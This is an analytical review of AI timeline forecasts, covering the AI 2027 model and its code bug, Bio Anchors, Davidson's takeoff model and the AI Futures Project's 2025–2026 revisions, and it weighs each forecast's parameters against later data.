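titotal showed that past data could do little to make up for any weakness in the conceptual case for the AI 2027 curve. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. One was the AI 2027 curve with α at 8.4 percent, and in the other progress speeds up more gently. Both fit almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a few months. Lifland replied that the gentler curve felt less plausible to him, which may be right, but the data cannot confirm it.

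The review then drew six curves that someone could defend if allowed to explain away some of the points. It endorsed none of them.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's medians | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
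| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten-hour tasks | never | never |

Another check is to run a model backwards. The simulation multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor that represents help from AI. The factor starts at about 1.1, based on AI's help in 2025, and rises to 8.5 in Lifland's version when the superhuman coder arrives. When the reviewer ran Jurkovic's version back to 2022, it implied that AI progress had become 66 percent faster in three years, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

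The review blamed the choice of equation, but the cause turned out to be a programming mistake. If s is the share of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has covered, the code used

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^s

when the forecasters had intended

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^s

Both formulas give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, but halfway the code gives 3.06 and the intended formula gives 1.87. The code therefore greatly overstated AI's help in the years before the superhuman coder. Going back in time, its factor falls towards zero, as if human researchers had once made no progress at all, when it should fall towards one, the speed of humans working alone. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error changed the median by about nine months.

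Running the model backwards before publication would probably have revealed this, but AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits that nobody did. Fixing the bug made the accelerating curve match past time horizons much better and the exponential curve match them worse. The group attributed the improvement to luck.

### A fit and a graph outside the model

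The second method rested on less data than it appeared to. The write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and found that AI would match the best humans at some point in 2026. This fit required assuming a ceiling on scores, which the write-up set at about 2.0, above the 1.5 it took as the best human level. When titotal fitted the curve without assuming a ceiling, scores levelled off almost at once. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied convincingly that the benchmark's reference solutions already score 1.0, so a ceiling of about half that makes no sense.

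The simulation never used the fitted curve, and the forecasters had a weaker answer to this criticism. Each of them entered a range of dates by hand, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, and the reviewer withdrew a charge of falsehood after finding it, but a reader could easily have assumed that the dates came from the fit. Lifland said that the fit had informed them. The write-up's only stated reason for departing from the fit was that early 2025 had brought no new record scores. That suggests a later date than the fit's, but Jurkovic's range was mostly earlier.

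A graph in the scenario itself, which had not come from the model, caused more trouble. It showed time horizons curving upwards to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to its caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, but the model used 10 percent. The graph also gave the newest AI system a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and omitted the two oldest systems, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. By then Alexander had presented a version of the graph as the scenario's prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that a new data point was consistent with it. After plotting simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent them.

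This was a simple case of false accuracy. Readers who compared new AI systems with the line believed they were testing a forecast, but no result could have been evidence for or against the model.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days in a forum comment and later at greater length. They accepted that the graph was misleading and that the parts of the second method fitted together badly. They agreed that they should have explained more clearly in the write-up that its "exponential" case also accelerates once AI helps with research and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

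They also dropped one argument for acceleration. In the write-up, they had inferred that progress was faster because companies now release models sooner after training them, with a gap of seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3. But the shorter gap implies slower progress, since the two models were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest.

The group paid $500 each to the reviewer and another critic, Peter Johnson, under its advertised bounty programme for finding errors. Johnson's comments had already led to the May 2025 update. The largest correction in that update, which changed the first method's forecast by 13 months, was for diminishing returns. The original model had assumed that AI which doubles the speed of research also doubles the speed of progress, and did not account for ideas getting harder to find.

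Together the corrections moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. The AI Futures Project calls such revisions normal in a young field and stresses that 30 percent is still a serious possibility. Both points are reasonable, but the corrections lengthened the median wait, counted from April 2025, from 28 months to 55 without any new information about AI. A reader who had relied on the original median would have been misled, though one who had relied on the original 80 percent range would not, because November 2029 lies well inside it.

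The episode supports the defenders' claim that explicit models can be corrected. The economist Tyler Cowen took it as proof that such forecasts need formal peer review, and Mowshowitz answered that this *was* peer review, and that it had worked. But the reviewer wrote that they had been happy to ignore the model until the scenario kept spreading, by which time almost a million people had visited the website, so a less popular forecast might have kept its bug.

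### Judgement and the least bad model

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their method. They agreed that more testing against data would be desirable, but said it was not yet feasible for a model that includes everything important. They argued that omitting an effect they could not measure would in practice set it to zero, which is also a guess. For the same reason, they supported adjusting a fitted curve by judgement when the forecaster knows something that is not in the data.

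Their main example is the acceleration itself. The AI Futures Project now thinks that 45 percent was too low a probability for it. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon measures tasks by how long people need for them. The horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute if it grows faster than exponentially at some stage. The group also argues that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

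These arguments make some eventual acceleration plausible, but they do not establish when it would begin or how strong it would be, and the forecast date depends on both. In the forum discussion, the reviewer also pointed out that on the AI 2027 curve, the horizon eventually grows from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks. AI's help with research cannot explain the jump, because the model adds that separately, and five weeks is too short for ordinary researchers to train a new system. Nobody in the discussion gave a mechanism that would explain it.

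The AI Futures Project defends publishing such a model by arguing that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Lifland and Kokotajlo called theirs the "least bad" model of AI timelines and invited others to do better. The review had advised making plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The group agreed, but asked what "extreme uncertainty" means. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI company staff who expect human-level AI soon, and these lead to very different plans.

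Others defended the model as a practical tool. One commenter who had written technology forecasts for over a decade ranked it in the top 1 percent of such reports, and said they are useful for exploring assumptions but misused when people believe the conclusion. A writer on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but doubted that the field has plans that work well on both short and long timelines, since someone who expects human-level AI within a few years should go into policy work now, while someone who expects it in thirty years should build expertise first. A compromise may serve neither case well.

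The best rejoinder came from an otherwise sympathetic commenter, who argued that if a curve is very sensitive to its parameters and the forecaster picks the ones that feel right, the forecaster might as well draw the curve by hand. On this view, the forecast still gives the opinion of some well-informed people, which is worth having, but the equations add no independent evidence, and being the least bad model does not make it useful. Mowshowitz agreed that a model has to meet some minimum standard, but thought that this one did. He suggested keeping the simple first method with wider uncertainty and using the list of gaps only as an aid to thinking.

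The rejoinder goes slightly too far, because the model changed its makers' minds, which it could not have done by merely restating their intuitions. Lifland told AXRP that his median for human-level AI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after METR's data and his work on the first model, and Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in large part because of that model. Making the assumptions explicit also let Johnson notice that diminishing returns were missing, which he could not have seen in a hand-drawn curve. These are reasons to build the model and let others criticise it, but not to trust the year it predicts. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

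### Disagreement about structure

In a long forum exchange with Lifland, Johnson argued that the model's two sources of acceleration, shrinking doubling times and AI's help with research, determined the result almost regardless of the other inputs. He wanted this stated at the start, along with tests of the model without those two sources. He also suspected double counting. The forecasters cited METR's finding that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, about twice the long-run pace, as evidence that doubling times were shrinking. If AI's help with research had already caused that speed-up, the speed-up could not also be evidence for a separate effect.

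Lifland answered that a more rigorous version would have reached similar conclusions. The available figures mostly support Johnson. After the May update, the two methods gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said that someone certain that doubling times do not shrink by themselves would get a figure only somewhat above 10 percent. According to titotal, removing AI's help with research from the original second method moved Lifland's median about four years later. The numerical estimates also mattered, since FutureSearch used the same second method with its own estimates and also got a median four years later than Lifland's. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* attributes the company's disagreement to a different view of what it would take for a leading laboratory to develop such a coder.

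Differences between models are harder to resolve by changing numbers. Epoch AI's GATE is an economic model of takeoff in which AI automation earns money, companies invest that money in chip factories, and the new chips allow more automation. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing GATE, praises its treatment of investment but finds "fatal assumptions" in its treatment of research. As far as he could tell, GATE in effect ignored the possibility that AI might become much faster or better than human researchers, or might greatly change how quickly people can build chip factories.

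When Greenblatt ran GATE on its website, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median, so he put at least a 50% chance on a takeoff to which GATE assigned less than 5%. He tried changing the parameters and thought, though he was not certain, that no setting could reproduce his view.

A member of the AI 2027 team said in the forum discussion that he could sympathise with sceptics who rejected his group's framework rather than its numbers, because he felt much the same about GATE. One commenter concluded that forecasters should stop refining parameter ranges and instead test basic assumptions, such as whether software alone can sustain an explosion and whether AI could rapidly expand chip production. The team member objected that his group's model does not assume an explosion, since many of its runs do not produce one and its 90th percentile for superintelligence falls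 after 2100. This answers the charge that the conclusion is fixed in advance, but it does not help a reader choose between AI 2027's framework and GATE's, because each model's percentiles describe only its own runs.

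## The forecasts of 2020 and 2023 against later data

It is too early to tell whether GATE or AI 2027 is more accurate, but two older models have been public long enough that their inputs can be compared with later data. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report known as Bio Anchors in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, and her colleague Tom Davidson extended it into a model of takeoff in 2023. Both tried to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can. It has not been built, so nobody can check their dates yet.

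### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

In September 2020, Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", whose effect on the economy would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Her calculation combines three estimates: how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, and how fast the largest affordable training run grows as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. The forecast date is when the largest affordable training run reaches the required amount of computation.

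Cotra couldn't learn from any existing AI how much computation would be enough, so she based her estimates on biology. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, puts the human brain's computation at about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra's central guess was that an equally capable AI would need ten times that. The amount of training would depend on how long the AI has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which might be seconds or years. She called this the horizon length and based three of her six "anchors" on it.

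| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after an intermediate time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
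| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The table lists the median number of operations for each anchor, and each anchor had a wide spread. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so even the lowest median was 100,000 times as high.

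The weighted result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, rounded the median to 2050 and said the model's results had been close to her overall view at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the report's method but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it was useful for setting limits on the date.

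### Davidson's feedback loops

Bio Anchors assumes that algorithms and chips improve at a steady rate. Davidson's model makes both rates depend on research spending, using growth equations of the kind Jones introduced. It also lets AI take over part of the research before AGI arrives, so each step of automation brings the next one closer.

He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do 100 percent. His central estimates were 10^36 operations to train AGI and a ten-thousandth of that to reach the 20 percent level. In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can do 6 percent of the work, and spending then grows faster. Another parameter sets how much the tasks that AI cannot do slow down the rest. The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 lesser ones.

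With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work in about 2036 and all of it in about 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective, gives the median as 2043. Assuming AGI by 2100, Davidson's own probabilities were 25 percent for a takeoff of less than a year, 50 percent for less than three years and 80 percent for less than ten. He said these probabilities were still in flux and not robust. He would have raised the chance of a takeoff within a year to 40 percent if AGI needed only 10^31 operations.

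One problem is visible only in the code, which derives the computation required for every level of automation from the same two numbers. Let T be the computation needed for 100 percent of the work and G the ratio between that and the computation needed for 20 percent. The requirement for 5 percent is then T / G^1.36, or about 10^30.6 with Davidson's values. Suppose the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but the 20 percent level needs the same amount as before. T rises to 10^39, G rises to 10^7, and the requirement for 5 percent *falls* to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of its old value. In the model, investors wake up roughly two and a half years earlier because the last tasks got harder, which makes no sense. Giving every parameter a generous range would not remove this fault, because it comes from the structure of the model.

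### Growth in effective compute

John Crox updated Davidson's model in February 2025 with Epoch AI's figures on AI trends, which draw on data from after 2020. Alexander used that work to score Bio Anchors too. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Training compute also happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Over five years, the expected rate would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the reported rate by about 140,000.

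Crox's own write-up gives different figures, about 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold. The two comparisons are consistent once each total is split into its parts. All numbers in the table are multiples per year, and the expected growth in training computation is the total divided by the algorithmic part.

| | Training computation | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, Alexander's comparison | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
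| Expected, Crox's comparison | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Later data, Alexander's comparison | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Later data, Crox's comparison | 4 to 5 | 3 | about 12 |

Crox and Alexander agree about algorithms but differ about training computation. Crox took the expected figure from the default settings of the model's online version, in which spending on training grows about 1.9-fold a year and chips improve very slowly. Alexander's comparison counts cheaper chips as a separate factor, which probably explains most of the gap between 2.0 and 2.8.

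The choice of baseline affects how much credit the forecasters deserve. Alexander praises Cotra and Davidson for more or less predicting the boom in data centres, since they came close on spending and chip prices. With Crox's baseline, training computation grew at least twice as fast as expected, which makes the praise harder to justify. Algorithms were the largest source of error by both sets of figures, accounting for about three-quarters of the total shortfall on a logarithmic scale by Alexander's and a little over half by Crox's.

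Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 1.7-fold each year.

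Cotra then slowed that rate to one halving every two to three and a half years, or a 1.2- to 1.4-fold improvement a year. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods to a narrow test such as AlexNet's, but not to a transformative AI that does not exist. She told readers that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component and that many of them would want to change it. Her adjustment explains about 30 percent of the shortfall in forecast algorithmic progress. The rest came from the study's own rate, so the forecast would have been too slow even without her adjustment.

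Alexander says the study's figure was low because it measured progress at matching AlexNet. That task had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings, while plenty remained at the frontier. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, but this also makes the threefold figure uncertain. So does Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the gains depend on scale, and Crox's own conservative scenario uses 1.5-fold instead. The forecasts have therefore missed a later estimate by a wide margin, but that estimate could change.

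### Correcting the date

Alexander concludes that correcting the growth rates of computation and algorithmic efficiency would make the Bio Anchors forecast look prescient today. He cites Crox's result of 2030 for Davidson's model, but updating these growth rates was only one of the two changes Crox made to get that result.

| Inputs changed in Davidson's model | AI able to do all economic tasks |
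|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox cut the training requirement for AGI from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 were trained with about 10^27 effective operations and could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. Going from 2.5 to 100 percent takes roughly a 200,000-fold increase, and multiplying 10^27 by 200,000 gives the new requirement.

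Unlike the growth rates, the 2.5 percent does not come from data. Crox supported it with METR's early tests and interviews with AI researchers, but said it was hard to ground empirically and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable. Changing this number alone moves the date more than changing the growth rates does. The model's structure let someone repair it by replacing two inputs, which is a reason to write models down, but one of the replacements is another guess.

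Crox then sketched three scenarios, two of which allowed for slower growth as training runs become expensive. AI could do every task by 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario and by about 2035 in the conservative one. His overall average was 2030. In the aggressive scenario, AI would do every task by the end of 2026. That date is now close, and AI still cannot do this. Crox has conceded that data centres will very likely cost more than he assumed.

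Alexander notes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters. This is weak evidence, because forecasters can adjust a model until it gives an answer they find sensible. In an earlier review of Davidson's model, Alexander suspected that this happens unintentionally with most AI timelines. One reader of the retrospective suspected the same of Bio Anchors, and thought Cotra might have changed something else to keep a respectable date if she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress.

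Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice in the figure for algorithmic progress because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind. That is a fair defence of that figure, but other inputs left a lot of room for judgement. Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing each value with his own and getting a median of about 2030. He says the exercise changed his intuitions rather than merely recording them. Even so, the same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, depending on who chose the inputs.

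### The objections in hindsight

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method because he thought comparisons with biology give almost no information about dates. He expected a new paradigm in AI to make any such calculation irrelevant before its date came. The essay opens with an imaginary argument against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky also believed, on separate grounds, that Cotra's dates were too late.

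In February 2026, Alexander judged that the new paradigm had not appeared and that AI had improved mostly through more computation and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra had assumed. He saw one break from this pattern, around 2024, when companies began training models to spend much more computation on each answer, but he did not think it was large enough to count as a new paradigm.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from later in 2026, argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued because the new models reason for longer before they answer. A commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace the many further tenfold increases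 in training computation that Cotra was counting on.

Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but so far not about its cause. The growth in effective compute that Bio Anchors missed explains most of why its date now looks too late, and that growth came from within the paradigm Cotra modelled. Still, Bio Anchors had no parameter for computation used to produce answers, and this omission mattered within five years.

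The two sides also disagree about the anchors. Alexander thinks they barely mattered, because the extreme ones cancel out and keeping only the most plausible middle anchor hardly changes the result. The reply compares this to an economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth but gives a 10 percent chance to the Second Coming and another 10 percent to aliens sharing their technology. Even if the extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the 2.5 percent forecast. A similar doubt applies to the evolution anchor, since nematodes account for over 90 percent of its computation and have little to do with how humans became intelligent.

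More generally, the reply argues that averaging works when the errors are modest and random. The product of five guesses, each off by about a factor of two in a random direction, is typically off by less than a factor of five. One very bad guess ruins the result however good the other four are. Alexander's case for ignoring the anchors is also weaker than it looks, because the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by a factor of ten million. Crossing that gap takes more than twelve years at the growth Cotra expected and about seven at the later rate. Crox also needed to cut the training requirement to get his date.

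The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, arguing that Bio Anchors, despite its complexity, mostly assumed that Moore's Law, the long decline in the cost of computation, would continue. By his figures, the model gave a 34 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers never improved, 52 percent if computation became about 900 times cheaper, and 78 percent if it became almost nine million times cheaper, as Cotra assumed. Each tenfold fall in cost therefore adds about six percentage points. A forecaster could get much the same result without using biology by spreading the probability evenly over about sixteen tenfold increases in computation.

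Moore's Law has not proved decisive, since most forecasters now expect AGI before the decline in costs would have to end. But nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parameters. He remarked in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress, which later proved wrong, rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

### Ranges that would still have missed

Cotra gave a probability distribution for the training requirement but single values for growth in spending and improvements in chips and algorithms. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, objected that her final distribution therefore left out much of the uncertainty and should be far wider. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, made the same objection and called the model overconfident. He also changed several of its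 values, which moved the median from 2052 to 2036.

Hobbhahn's dates have held up better than Cotra's, even though he underestimated how fast algorithms improve. He assumed that their efficiency doubled every 1.3 to 1.6 years, but threefold annual growth means doubling in under eight months. His forecast was earlier partly because he thought AI would need about a third of the brain's computation, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. He wrongly expected chips to improve more slowly than Cotra had predicted, and later withdrew that prediction because he had overlooked the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI chips use. By December 2023 his median forecast for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

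Replacing the fixed values with ranges would have widened the forecast, but perhaps not by enough. The studies Cotra knew of suggested that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 13 to 36 months, or gains of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew from this range would never have included a threefold gain. Davidson ran simulations with a range for each parameter, and his median was still in the 2040s. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis would have revealed how much the forecast depended on algorithms. It probably would have, and someone might then have looked for better evidence. But the analysis could not have produced the right number unless Cotra had allowed for the possibility that every available study had measured the wrong kind of task.

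Alexander estimates that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10 percent chance to AGI arriving by today's median date. One forecast cannot prove that Cotra was badly calibrated, and today's median is only a forecast too. But an official who read Bio Anchors in 2020 and prepared only for outcomes to which it gave more than a 10 percent chance would have had no plan for the date that many forecasters now consider the most likely. Bio Anchors made AGI look further away than it now does, and the safe uncertainty fallacy ignores the possibility of errors in that direction.

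A commenter on the reply to Alexander had faced a similar choice on a much smaller scale. In 2015 his employer wanted an estimate of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars, and reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold. He left the number out, explained why at the start of his report, and drew a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond in each case. Cotra's report contained material for a similar flowchart, because it showed which developments would bring AGI closer, but most of the discussion was about the median.

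## The AI Futures Project's forecasts against later data

For years, there was little new data to compare with the inputs of Bio Anchors and Davidson's model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts every few months since December 2025 and explained each revision. These forecasts are the closest thing to a test of a takeoff model as new data arrives.

### The AI Futures Model

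In December 2025 the group replaced its AI 2027 models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages.

The first stage, in which AI takes over coding, ends with the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Each forecaster chooses the time horizon that AI would need to reach this milestone. The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon, then calculates when a leading company will have that much. Progress in the model slows if chips, money or researchers become harder to add, and speeds up as AI does more of the research.

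In the second stage, AI acquires what the group calls research taste, the judgement needed to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. A company with automated coding can set up experiments faster, but still needs computing power to run them. The length of this stage therefore depends on how good AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. The stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

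In the third stage, AI does all the research on its successors. With Lifland's median parameters, if only AI's taste improved and it got no extra computation, each doubling of its contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of his simulated runs. In the earlier AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last.

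The AI Futures Project preferred a model to expert opinion because experts disagree widely, few seem to have studied the question closely, and their answers depend on how it is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every job. The group also argued that others can inspect a model more easily than an intuition.

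Simple extrapolation is also easy to inspect, but it leaves out factors that could change the trend. At the end of 2025, a leading AI company earned about $20 billion a year, and that figure was roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031, but every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off. Extending METR's trend by calendar date ignores both AI's help with research and any slowdown in the supply of chips.

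These are good reasons to build a model, but only some of its parameter values come from data. The group calls the rest intuitive guesses. One of them, as in the AI 2027 model, is whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and it greatly affects the forecast. Kokotajlo's version gave 2029 for the Automated Coder, but 2034 if every doubling was equally hard. A forum commenter who made the same change on the project's website got 2042.

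### Why the dates moved later

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model predicted that AI 2027's "superhuman coder" would arrive in December 2031. The old model had predicted January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they did not. The group broke down the larger gap, about five years, as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before it fully automates coding | 2 years later |
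| Computation and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year later |
| Experiments need their own supply of computation | 1 year later |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year later |

New data accounted for only 0.6 of the five years, because time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old parameters implied. The largest part came from adding diminishing returns and from a new formula for AI's early contribution, which a bug in the old code had exaggerated.

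The forecasters then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. He felt that a later date was more cautious, although he also raised the chance of very rapid progress within a year.

Both forecasters sensibly allowed for unknown errors, but they chose to do so by moving their dates later, because the old model had erred towards early dates. A model can just as easily leave out something that would bring the date forward.

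Kokotajlo also mentioned private information that pointed to shorter timelines, and said he expected to shorten his own in his next revision. A well-calibrated forecast includes everything the forecaster knows, so he should already have made any change he expected to make. His published median was therefore later than his own evidence supported, by an amount he did not state.

### Grading the scenario

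*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It scored the pace of progress on each quantity, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast as predicted.

The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 had predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the scenario had a leading company reaching that value. Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on which forecast is used for comparison. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model with AI 2027's timing, but at only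 0.66 times the pace in the scenario's misleading graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories in several ways, which put overall progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. They settled on roughly 65 percent. Counting each prediction separately would have given an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but they considered this a worse guide.

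The choice matters if anyone uses the pace to predict a date. AI 2027 puts full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58 percent of that pace it would take 36 months, until April 2028, and at 84 percent it would take 25 months, until May 2027. The same results therefore support dates almost a year apart, even if the pace stays constant.

One critic objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of what AI does in practice. The group itself estimated that AI's speed-up of software research was only 17 percent of the predicted level. It had lowered its estimate of what that speed-up had been at the start of 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original one for the start. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.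 Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but the critic was right to worry about the research speed-up, because a takeoff depends on it.

By July, new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75 percent, and in August the group gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. For the August estimate, the group had removed the oldest predictions from its February list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the rise may have come from dropping a poor result. It also acknowledged clear misses, since the survey it was using had not shown public concern about AI growing as predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

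### The revisions of 2026

A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* asked how volatile the forecasts were and whether they could change sharply with little warning. Changes to the forecasts over the next nine months provided an answer. The dates below are medians for the Automated Coder, except in the last row.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | New model, with less early help from AI |
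| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo cut the horizon required from three years to one |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed-up and revenue added as methods; AI 2027 graded as closer to schedule |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) cited a new version of METR's measurements and results for three new AI models. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

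Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. His median had moved by well over a year, so the new requirement explains only part of the change. Lifland's median moved about as far without a new requirement. Still, Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through his impression of the model. No measurement shows whether one year is a better requirement than three. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether one month would be enough or whether AI would need 100 years.

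In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: the horizon an Automated Coder needs is unknown, and there is disagreement over how much easier each doubling gets.

They therefore added two other methods. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue and guesses how much a company would earn when it automated coding. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If U is the uplift today, D is the time that U − 1 takes to double, and U* is the uplift at the milestone, then

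months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required uplift at 20. The formula gives 21 months, putting the date at May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. Uplift is an improvement on time horizons in this respect, because the choice of required time horizon could move the date by years.

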